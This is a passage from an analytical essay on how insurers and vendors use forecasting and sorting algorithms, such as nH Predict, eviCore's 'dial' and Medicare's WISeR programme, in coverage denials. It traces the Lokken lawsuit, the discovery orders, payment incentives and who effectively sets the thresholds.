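The medical director then compares the woman's records with Medicare's criteria. She qualifies if, among other things, she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility. If the medical director decides that she no longer qualifies, the facility tells her that her coverage is ending by giving her a *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage*. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

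naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators who work on continued stays, about 460 other clinicians who review prior authorization requests, and the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. Andrea Vogler, the senior medical director who oversees the medical directors' training, swore that new directors train for eight to twelve weeks and that specialists in Medicare's criteria for each type of facility provide part of the training.

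UnitedHealth's lawyers compare the reviews to the assessments Medicare requires of facilities, the first of which is due by the eighth day. Regular checks are normal, but Medicare's deadline is the same for every patient, while a forecast gives each patient a different date. Whatever shaped the forecast therefore also helps determine when the patient has to justify her stay. The model can affect the number of denials this way without issuing any, much like the sorting model that UnitedHealthcare tested for medical procedures.

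### Two accounts of the same tool

The plaintiffs allege that the forecasts are binding in practice. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that the company calls the model's outputs recommendations but doesn't let employees depart from them, and that it disciplines or fires those who do. It also says that naviHealth evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the model.

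STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the original complaint cited STAT to support its allegation about discipline, and that some plaintiffs say they paid up to $70,000 themselves to continue their care.

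The plaintiffs' lawyers see a pattern in the timing of the denials. They allege that coverage ended after about 8 days for Darlene Buckner, 14 for Glennette Kell and 19 for Gene Lokken. They say the company cut off coverage for Frank Perry's four stays after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days.

These numbers are consistent with either side's account, because the dates would vary from patient to patient whether individual forecasts dictated them or physicians chose them. A much better test would compare the day each patient's coverage ended with the day nH Predict had forecast for that patient. Close matches across many patients would be hard for the company to explain, though some would occur even if physicians chose the dates, because a good forecast should often be close to the day a patient is ready to leave.

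UnitedHealth's main answer is that only physicians deny care. Druga swore that naviHealth "does not use" nH Predict or its reports to deny care or make adverse determinations, and that medical directors make these determinations by applying Medicare's criteria.

The company's lawyers wrote that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and have never relied on it to deny a prior authorization request. They cite the declaration of their witness, Druga, for both statements, but neither is in it. She does say, however, that from 2019, when a reviewer couldn't approve a nursing facility request and referred it to a medical director, the workflow included running an nH Predict report. naviHealth stopped this in May 2023.

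So for almost four years, staff ran a forecast when a case went to the medical director, who could deny it. Druga doesn't say whether the medical director saw the report or why naviHealth ended the practice. The medical directors may well have ignored it, and the difference between her wording and the lawyers' may only be loose drafting. But a physician who has just read that similar patients go home after 12 days might judge a borderline case differently, even if she believes she is applying only Medicare's criteria.

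Her account is also hard to reconcile with the January 2022 presentation that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. In it, a coordinator runs nH Predict to find the "optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. A model trained only on nursing facility stays can't directly compare a nursing facility with a rehabilitation hospital. Either the presentation overstated what the model did, as UnitedHealthcare has suggested, or staff used the model for a choice that its data don't cover.

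The coordinators' role probably matters more than who signs the denial. A coordinator can't deny care, but she decides when to review a case and whether to refer it to a medical director. If her performance rating depends on patients' stays matching the forecast, she has a reason to refer more of the patients who outstay it. UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that it didn't pay medical directors according to how many requests they denied. It resisted producing the coordinators' performance metrics, arguing that coordinators don't make denials.

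### Ten patients and one forecast

The effect of a forecast depends heavily on what staff do with it. In an invented example, ten similar patients each stay exactly as long as they need to: 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 27 and 41 days. The mean is 18 days and the median is 15. A model that predicts the mean will forecast 18 days for the next similar patient.

In one sense, this forecast is as good as a single number can be, because its errors cancel out across the group, but only one of the ten patients stays 18 days.

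If the insurer treats the 18-day average as a limit, it saves money by cutting 35 of the ten patients' 180 days, all from the three who recover most slowly. The patient who needed 21 days loses 3, the one who needed 27 loses 9, and the one who needed 41 loses 23. The other seven gain nothing, since the patient who was ready to leave after 8 days, for example, has no use for another 10.

If the vendor retrained the model on the shortened stays, the new mean would be 14.5 days, and using that as the next limit would shorten stays again.

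| Rule | Stays in days | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 27, 41 | 180 | 18 |
| Limit of 18 | 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 145 | 14.5 |
| Limit of 14.5 | 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, and five stays of 14.5 | 129.5 | 12.95 |

After enough rounds, the forecast would approach 8 days, the shortest stay in the group. The model would fit its data at each round, so an accuracy check against the latest stays wouldn't reveal the problem. No public evidence shows that naviHealth has retrained nH Predict on stays that its own reviews had shortened.

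A model that predicted the median instead of the mean would start with a limit of 15 days and cut 48 days from five patients' stays, which is harsher than the mean in the first round. But the limit would be far more stable, because retraining would lower it to 14.5 and then 14.25, and never below 14. A programmer could choose between the mean and the median for purely technical reasons and still change which patients go home early.

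All of this assumes that the forecast works as a limit, which is roughly what the plaintiffs allege. The company says that day 18 is only when someone reviews the case. If the reviewers approved more time for all three patients still in the facility after that day, nobody would lose any care. If they refused all three, the result would be the same as under the limit, even though a physician had made every decision.

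The timing of the review would still matter. Seven of every ten patients would remain after day 12, compared with three after day 18. If one review in ten ended in a mistaken denial, moving the review from day 18 to day 12 would raise the expected number of mistakes from 0.3 to 0.7 per ten patients. But with a later review, the insurer may go on paying for patients who could already have gone home.

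The same ten patients show why the wording of the 1% target matters. If the target applied to each patient, an 18-day forecast would leave a margin of about four hours either way, and only one of the ten would meet it without interference. If it applied to the coordinator's average, the group would meet it exactly without anyone's stay being cut short. An average target could still create pressure in a bad month. If the slowest patient needed 60 days instead of 41, the coordinator would have to cut about 17 days in total to get back within 1%.

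### From seven claims to two

The plaintiffs filed seven claims, including fraud, breach of contract and violations of state insurance law. *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, a commentary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, quotes their central charge that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. The complaint's best-known figure, a "90% error rate", refers to denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure the model's errors.

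UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, and in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim did so in part (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed five of the seven claims because of *preemption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Medicare Act has a broad preemption clause that stops states from imposing their own standards on Medicare Advantage plans. The dismissed claims would have required the court to evaluate Medicare's standards, while the surviving contract claims required it only to look at UnitedHealthcare's own documents (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

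Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Both rest on the *evidence of coverage*, the document that tells members what their plan covers and how it works. The document said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care, and Tunheim framed the question as whether the company kept to that statement when it allegedly used AI. He refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but in June 2025 he confirmed that the plaintiffs could rely only on breaches of the document's terms.

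The case survived because this changed the question before the court. The plaintiffs sued because they believed they had needed more care. The court will instead decide whether the company broke a promise about who makes decisions, since ruling on whether the plaintiffs needed more care would mean applying Medicare's standards.

Coordinators are presumably "clinical services staff", so UnitedHealth could argue that it kept its promise even if the coordinators relied heavily on the forecast. The plaintiffs would answer that a person who may not depart from a model's output isn't deciding anything. The outcome may depend on how much freedom the staff had, which makes the evidence about targets and discipline central to the case.

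The plaintiffs also rely on a second term, which requires the company to explain its denials in writing. If a forecast contributed to a denial and the letter cited only Medicare's criteria, the explanation was arguably incomplete. UnitedHealth's lawyers reply that federal rules govern the content of these notices.

### What the plaintiffs can see

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, with broader discovery only if their claims survived. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 because she thought splitting the process would cause delay and duplicate work, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

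The two sides then disputed what the company had to hand over. Elkins settled most of the dispute on March 9, 2026, in the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
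| Claims review | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |
| Internal analysis | Documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Documents on compliance with generally accepted medical standards |
| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims or projected savings on them | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
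| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The company also had to identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class, which lets the plaintiffs look for a pattern beyond their own cases.

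In her order, Elkins excluded documents about rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals because Druga had sworn that naviHealth didn't use the model there and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. She left the main dispute, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later. She mentioned that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose after it began using naviHealth, but she took this from the Senate report, so it isn't a finding by the court.

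Lawyers for the Estate of Gene B. Lokken say UnitedHealth first answered that its "Responsible AI Board" did not exist, then later acknowledged a body called the Artificial Intelligence Review Board. That board's oversight records might show whether it studied nH Predict at all and, if it did, whether anyone inside the company worried about coordinators treating forecasts as deadlines.

The order lets the plaintiffs learn what the designers wanted and what they expected to gain, but not inspect the data and rules that turn a patient's record into a number of days. The plaintiffs therefore can't check for themselves whether the model predicts a mean or a median, or how it treats patients who died or went back to hospital. The order would cover a memo about retraining but not the retraining data. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*,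 another law firm's commentary, is thus only half right to take the order as a sign that courts may force companies to disclose the "inner workings" of such tools.

Elkins's reasoning follows from the February 2025 ruling. If the question is whether a person or a model made the decision, it doesn't much matter how the model arrived at its number. But most of the model's value choices would be in those withheld details, so the surviving claims direct the evidence away from them.

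The company originally had 21 days to deliver the documents. Its lawyers said they couldn't collect records going back nearly nine years in that time, and Elkins gave them until April 29, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. Much of what the plaintiffs receive may never become public, because documents produced in discovery go to the opposing lawyers, and only some of those documents end up in open court filings.

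### What did members pay for?

The plaintiffs now argue, among other things, that every member of the proposed class overpaid. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls this a "price premium". They say members paid for a plan in which clinicians would review their claims, and that a plan that used nH Predict instead was worth less. This argument has a legal advantage because it doesn't require working out how many more days of care each patient should have had.

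UnitedHealth Group responded with the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars lawsuits to recover the difference between a rate that a regulator approved and the rate it might otherwise have approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS each year, and CMS approves or rejects them. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the company argues that the doctrine would completely bar the overpayment theory. It also notes that many members pay no premium, which makes it harder to see what those members overpaid.

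The plaintiffs objected that the defence came more than a year late. They also cited an earlier insurance case in the same district, where the doctrine didn't protect a practice the insurer had never disclosed to the regulator. If the court takes the same view here, the defence could depend partly on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict. The plaintiffs had already asked for those disclosures in March.

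On September 1, 2026, Elkins let the company add the defence to its answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not rule that the defence was correct, and the plaintiffs' complaint stayed the same.

She also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. The deadline was originally in May, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had moved it to September 14. In August, UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath and that a trial was more than eighteen months away, which means 2028 at the earliest. Before then, the plaintiffs must persuade the court to let them sue on behalf of a class, and UnitedHealth will presumably argue that thousands of separate medical decisions have too little in common.

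### When the insurer is only a customer

In *Lokken*, the insurer and the vendor belong to the same corporate group, but in *Barrows v. Humana*, a similar suit in the Western District of Kentucky, the insurer was a naviHealth customer. Georgetown Law's *Award damages to plaintiffs*, a list of health care lawsuits, described *Barrows* in May 2025 as a Medicare Advantage case about AI, with the parties still filing their arguments.

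The difference affects what evidence plaintiffs can get and what each insurer can say in its defense. UnitedHealth can't easily say it didn't know how its sister company designed the model. Humana might never have seen the design documents, and plaintiffs suing it would probably need a subpoena to get them from naviHealth, which isn't named in the title of the case. Humana could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it bought a planning tool and didn't know how the vendor had built it.

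That would be a weak defence to a claim like the one that survived in Minnesota. An insurer that promises its members decisions by clinicians has to keep the promise whether it owns the forecasting tool or rents it. The result would depend on the wording of Humana's coverage documents and on how its staff and naviHealth's used the forecasts.

Lokken may also provide evidence about naviHealth's other customers. UnitedHealth's lawyers objected to producing records from before July 2019 because naviHealth didn't work for UnitedHealthcare until then, so the older records would concern other insurers. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to go back to 2017 anyway, the year Humana's contract with naviHealth began. The plaintiffs might therefore learn whether coordinators treated forecasts the same way before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. If so, it would be harder to blame the practice on UnitedHealth.

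### What a verdict would settle

If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who makes decisions. Other insurers with similar wording in their contracts might then give coordinators and physicians more freedom to depart from a forecast. A win wouldn't establish that nH Predict's forecasts were too short or that any particular patient needed another week. Even if a forecast was medically sound, UnitedHealth could have breached the contract by using it in place of the clinician who was supposed to decide.

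If UnitedHealth wins because physicians made the decisions, that would be good evidence against the strongest version of the plaintiffs' story, but it wouldn't show that the review dates were sensible or that the model had no influence on which patients the physicians saw. The company could also win for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as the court refusing to certify a class or deciding that the plaintiffs can't prove damages. If the parties settle, the court may make no findings.

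A loss would not necessarily force UnitedHealth to change the model, either. Medicare's rules limit how insurers can use algorithms, but Lokken concerns a promise that UnitedHealth itself made. The company could give the next patient with a broken hip the same 18-day forecast and rewrite its evidence of coverage to disclose that a forecast helps determine when it reviews a stay. It would then have a much stronger defense against the next contract claim.

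## Who effectively sets the values?

*Lokken* is about who applied the standard to patients' stays, not who shaped it. One way to determine who shaped it is to look at what each party can change. A party sets a value to the extent that it can alter the outcome by changing a parameter of the system.

Both halves of this test matter. A vendor can redesign the screens of its software without affecting anyone's care. A patient's doctor may know that a threshold is wrong for her but has no power to change it. The test must also count only what a party can do in the ordinary course of its work. Congress could rewrite any rule in American health insurance, but it would have to learn that the rule existed and then pass a law, so in practice it has almost no power over a threshold inside a vendor's software.

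The table applies the test to a Medicare Advantage patient's nursing facility stay. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Parameter | Legislature | Regulator | Deployer | Vendor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of need | Some: sets the general phrase | Strong where its manual is detailed | Some: fills gaps | Strong where the manual is silent and the insurer licenses its text | Some: interprets the words in each case |
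| Cut-off | Little | Some: fixes a few numbers | Strong if it edits the licensed text | Strong if the insurer doesn't edit | Some: a physician can make exceptions |
| Which cases get human review | Little | Some: requires a professional to review denials | Strong: chooses which services need approval | Strong if it runs the sorting software | Some: coordinators choose which cases to refer |
| Date of review | Little | Little | Some: can set a policy | Strong if staff follow its forecast | Strong if they don't |
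| Staff targets | Little | Little | Strong for its own staff | Strong for its own staff | Little |

No party is rated strong in every row, and most of the vendor's strong ratings depend on conditions that outsiders can rarely check. Lawmakers and regulators have paid far more attention to the top row than to the bottom ones, even though a company can change the last three parameters without changing its written criteria.

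### The dial

The clearest account of a company adjusting which cases people review comes from an October 2024 investigation of eviCore by the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. EviCore reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, which together cover about 100 million people, and writes the guidelines its reviewers use. The insurer Cigna took it over in 2018.

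Some insiders call eviCore's sorting algorithm "the dial". A doctor's office enters the patient's details, and the algorithm estimates how likely the request is to be approved. If the score is high enough, the software approves the request automatically. Requests with lower scores go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a denial. Five former employees said that eviCore can choose how high the score has to be. It might send everything under 95% to review, or only requests under 75%.

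Suppose 1,000 requests come in and the scores are accurate, meaning that reviewers would approve 85% of the requests that score 85%.

| Score | Requests | Average chance of approval | Denials if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 98% | 12 |
| 75% to 95% | 300 | 85% | 45 |
| Under 75% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

With the threshold at 75%, reviewers see 100 requests and deny 50. With the threshold at 95%, they see 400 and deny 95. Denials almost double, although the doctors and the guidelines are the same.

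The 45 extra denials could all be correct. Some doctors do order useless scans, and at the lower threshold the insurer would have paid for them. But someone has to decide how much inconvenience catching them is worth. If a scan costs $1,000 and a review costs $30, a company that counts only its own money should review any request with more than a 3% chance of denial, so it would set the threshold at 97%. If it also counts $100 per review for the patient's wait and the doctor's paperwork, the threshold falls to 87%.

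Former employees described three parties influencing eviCore's threshold. Aetna and Cigna asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Insurers also asked eviCore to be less strict when doctors or employers complained about denials. Several former employees said eviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge because eviCore wasn't saving them enough money to justify its contracts. By the parameter test, the insurer sets the value in the first case, employers and doctors have some influence in the second, and the vendor sets it alone in the third.

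eviCore's contracts give it a reason to care. Some insurers pay a flat rate for reviews. Under a *risk contract*, eviCore takes over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and eviCore keeps the cost to $9 million, it keeps the other $1 million or splits it with the insurer. It advertises a 3-to-1 return on what insurers pay it, and its salespeople have boasted of a 15% increase in denials.

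In its reply, Cigna said that eviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce doctors' paperwork. eviCore said it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines and doesn't interpret them differently for different clients. Cigna added that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers.

All of that is compatible with the former employees' description of how the dial works. The two sides contradict each other on one point. A former employee in the radiation oncology programme recalled executives asking staff to watch the guidelines more closely for a particular client because eviCore wasn't "showing savings". That account, like most of the investigation's interviews, is anonymous.

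Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any rules. He was more worried about the contracts, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request and a company that profits from denying requests may not provide one.

A reviewer can also change what happens to patients without denying anything. In a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid programme, eviCore reported that requests for cardiology scans had fallen 38% in just over a year. An eviCore executive elsewhere called this the "sentinel effect" and compared it to a sheriff coming to town. Cigna says doctors stop ordering inappropriate services once they know the latest evidence, while doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting for them takes too long. Either explanation could account for the drop, and denial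 rates don't include the care that doctors stopped requesting.

### UnitedHealthcare's own sorting model

Insurers can build adjustable decision systems without a vendor. For example, the sorting model UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 was named after the company's own Healthcare Economics department.

The model gives weight to a service's current denial rate, which could sustain itself. If reviewers often deny a service, the model sends them more requests for it, which leads to more denials. A service that reviewers rarely see has little chance to develop a high denial rate, even if many of the requests are unnecessary. The weight for reviewers' labour costs makes sense for a company trying to use its staff efficiently, but it means a patient's chance of avoiding review depends partly on how much the review would cost.

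UnitedHealthcare's own staff made the relevant choices. According to minutes that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, members of an internal committee worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. The committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to change some rules from "auto decision to force pend", which would send more cases to human reviewers.

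CVS, which owns Aetna, faced a similar choice when it tested a hospital admissions model it had built to "Maximize Approvals". It found that the model threatened profits because it approved too many cases that the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS also shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". These records are strong evidence that a preference for lower spending doesn't have to come from an outside author, since CVS could see what a more generous setting would cost and decided against it.

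### WISeR

Medicare itself is paying outside companies to review care. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs from January 2026 to December 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to traditional Medicare and covers more than a dozen kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Each state has one technology company as its reviewer. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

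The companies don't write the coverage criteria. They have to apply Medicare's, but they build the software that helps to apply them, and their pay depends on the result. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for each denial that qualifies:

Payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

- B is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently spent when a patient in that area received the service.
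- d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025.
- q is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%, which depends on measures such as accuracy and speed.

Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and contractors already denied 5% of claims. The company earns $950 for a denial at full quality, $855 for a denial at the lowest quality level, and nothing for an approval.

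CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses the payment if a doctor successfully resubmits within 120 days or wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

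These rules make it pointless to deny the same request repeatedly, but a denial is still worth much more to the company than an approval. If each reversal cost the company $50 in extra reviewing, a doubtful denial worth $950 if it stands would still pay on average unless doctors got more than 95% of such denials reversed. A provider can appeal only after giving the treatment and having the claim refused, so if the patient gives up, the company keeps the money.

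The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent too. A company with 1,000 paid denials would lose $47,500 if its multiplier fell from 100% to 95%, and could recover that with about 53 more denials. The threat of removal is a much stronger deterrent, provided that CMS's audits can find the bad denials and CMS is willing to act on them.

A regulator can limit how a vendor sets its criteria. For example, doctors who submit at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved become exempt from review for at least a year. CMS lets the vendor lower the 90% requirement, which favours doctors, but not raise it.

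The company has little reason to exempt a clinic whose approval rate is below 90%. If it approves 88 of a clinic's 100 requests, exempting the clinic would save $5,000 in reviews at $50 each but cost up to $11,400 in payments for the other 12. The company's own decisions also determine whether the clinic reaches 90%.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, maintains that WISeR leaves Medicare's substantive coverage requirements unchanged. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, rejected the idea that rights were therefore unchanged. It found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Medicare's regional contractors still formally pay or deny claims, but they have to follow the companies' determinations. CMS covers the cost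 of those contractors' reviews but pays the WISeR companies out of the savings. GAO concluded that these changes could affect which claims succeed, but said the actual effects were still unclear.

GAO also decided that the department should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it. Congress has since had chances to stop the programme. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the spending bill stalled.

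#### The first year

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. The released documents include CMS's agreements with all six companies, which set out payment, oversight and the grounds for penalties. The agreements take precedence over the participant guide if the two conflict. CMS updated the guide on December 23, 2025, nine days before the launch, because it had amended the payment terms.

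Records from the first months show that companies produced very different results under Medicare's criteria. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Ohio patients could therefore get approval without a real review, with no change to the coverage rules. In Washington, Virtix denied more requests than it approved during the first three months, according to EFF.

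CMS sent warning letters or demands for correction to four of the six companies between January and March. It questioned whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance, citing the company's "denial patterns". Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three. It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and a late start. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

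Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with others over WISeR's first six months. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in the use of services that WISeR doesn't cover. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the fall among patients affected by WISeR may have been larger.

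That is good evidence that the programme changed what doctors did, but it doesn't show how much of the missing care was useless. Some of the fall might be delay, since 16 Washington hospitals said in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Full official results for the first year will have to wait because CMS can't settle payments for the last quarter of 2026 until the end of April 2027.

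### Owners and customers

Insurers and vendors in this business commonly have the same owner. Optum owns InterQual and naviHealth, Cigna owns eviCore, and the insurer Elevance owns Carelon, the second-largest company in eviCore's market. All of these vendors except Carelon are known to work for their owners' competitors. Cigna is one of CVS's largest rivals, yet eviCore handles more than 60% of CVS's prior authorization requests in a given year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

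A vendor owned by one of the insurers it serves could be tempted to give its owner better service or to use what it learns about the others. ProPublica reports that eviCore, which Cigna owns, stops insurers from seeing one another's proprietary data. Aetna and Cigna both asked for "high touch" plans, which suggests that eviCore offered its owner and a competitor much the same product.

Some evidence suggests that naviHealth's practices were similar before Optum bought it. One of its documents appears to forecast a stay of 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, almost a year before the sale. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. This is a single case, and an accurate forecast would sometimes match the right day to end coverage by chance. But if the case was typical, the insurer's purchase of the vendor didn't cause these practices.

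MCG markets its independence, and its owner, Hearst, isn't an insurer, which removes one conflict of interest. But MCG still needs insurers to renew their licences, and they could leave if a rival's criteria saved them more money. Hospitals provide some balance because they also buy MCG and InterQual, and they would have reason to complain if the criteria led to too many refusals for their patients. eviCore sells its reviews to insurers and government programmes, so doctors who dislike its guidelines can't cancel the contract.

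How a vendor earns its money therefore seems to matter more than who owns it. *Inside CMS's Troubling WISeR Vendor List*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, objects that some WISeR companies have links to private equity, former insurance executives and insurer-backed venture funds. Those links may deserve scrutiny, but a company with none of them would still earn $950 for the denial in the example and nothing for the approval.

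### Does the reviewer have the last word?

UnitedHealthcare, CVS, eviCore and CMS all say that only clinicians, not software, issue denials. If clinicians really decide each case afresh, the forecasts and thresholds matter much less.

A former eviCore account executive said that human reviewers notice grey areas the algorithm might miss, and that eviCore would raise the denial rate this way. A reviewer may exercise real judgment in each case while someone else controls how many cases she judges.

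A reviewer also needs enough time to disagree with what she is given. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who joined eviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. She often reviewed requests from outside her specialty, and she quit after nine months. eviCore responded that its clinical staff had high satisfaction and retention rates. In 2023, former Cigna employees told ProPublica that in one of the insurer's claims systems, an algorithm flagged claims and medical directors denied them without seeing the patients' records.

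EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests under WISeR in the first three months, or roughly 330 every working day. Three full-time clinicians could review them all at Miller's pace, while spending half an hour on each would take about 20 clinicians. Either arrangement could meet, on paper, the requirement that a clinician review every denial, but only the second would leave much time to read a complicated record.

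A deadline can also determine the outcome. A background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) says that WISeR companies often meet the three-day limit by issuing an initial denial, which forces the doctor to resubmit. The committee prepared the paper for the repeal resolution and relied on reports from patients and providers, so the paper isn't a neutral measurement. If it is right, a rule that CMS wrote to get patients faster answers has led to more denials.

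There is less direct evidence that reviewers defer to software. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions, but gives no figure for WISeR's clinicians. CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that its reviewers could see its models' recommendations but had no instructions to read or rely on them, which leaves open how often they did either.

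UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test comes closer to measuring the tools' influence on clinicians. The Subcommittee attributes the rise in denials to clinicians who were using the sorting model. Even if the company is right that these clinicians made better decisions by looking more closely, their decisions changed when their tools did, so the decisions weren't independent of the tools.

Another tool that UnitedHealthcare approved that spring, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, points reviewers to important evidence in the record. In testing, it saved six to ten minutes per review. When committee members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. That is a reasonable check on the evidence the software finds, but it does little to catch omissions, because a reviewer can confirm that a highlighted note about good walking is genuine and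 never open the unhighlighted one about a fall.

A company could test its reviewers' independence fairly cheaply by giving the same files to two groups of clinicians, showing only one group the model's output, and comparing their decisions. If the decisions matched, that would support the company's assurance much better than a physician's signature on every denial.

### The case that insurers are in charge

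Insurers and vendors can reasonably object that this exaggerates the vendor's role. The insurer chooses the vendor, can edit the vendor's criteria or end the contract, and is accountable for the decision. The vendor only puts medical evidence into a usable form. If the criteria are too strict, the insurer either wanted them that way or failed to correct them.

The documents support much of this. Michigan's Blue Cross insurer edits the criteria it licenses, and Nebraska's switched vendors for some of its members. UnitedHealthcare contracts with more than 100 outside organisations that take on financial risk for members' care, and generally requires them to follow its internal committee's policies. Aetna and Cigna asked eviCore for more review, and CVS rejected its own more generous option. In these cases the insurer set the value, and calling it the vendor's would let the insurer avoid responsibility.

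The argument is weakest where the insurer doesn't know what the vendor has done. If eviCore moved its threshold without telling clients, as the former employees say, those clients couldn't have chosen the new setting or corrected it. They could still be at fault for signing a contract that let eviCore do this unnoticed.

The claim that vendors only codify evidence is also too strong. Benjamin Durkee, who chairs a committee on insurers at the American Society for Radiation Oncology, said that eviCore had generally made "a good faith" effort to respond to the society's concerns. But it still consistently denied proton beam therapy for some pelvic tumours, which the society's recommendations support and which costs more than the alternatives. The two organisations had access to the same research and wrote different rules, so at least one of them did more than codify the evidence.

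Patients may not know whose rule was used to deny them care. In 2021 an Ohio man named John Cupp received a letter from UnitedHealthcare that called a heart catheterization his doctor had ordered "not medically necessary". One sentence in 8-point type revealed that eviCore had made the decision. Cupp died of cardiac arrest a few months later. Three of the four cardiology experts whom ProPublica consulted thought the procedure was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with a different test, so the case doesn't prove that the denial was wrong or that it caused his death.

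An insurer can be responsible for coverage decisions while its vendor influences them, as a 2018 CMS audit shows. The audit of Health Care Service Corporation, a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer that had hired eviCore, found that eviCore had played a part in "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it hadn't kept its cancer guidelines up to date. Consistent with the objection, the insurer had picked the vendor and had to answer to CMS. But the error was in eviCore's guidelines, and eviCore retrained its own staff.

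## How can a contested rubric be validated?

CMS could fault eviCore's cancer guidelines for being out of date, but most disputes over a rubric can't be settled by such a simple test. For example, a patient who thinks 18 days is too short has no reference to check for the correct number.
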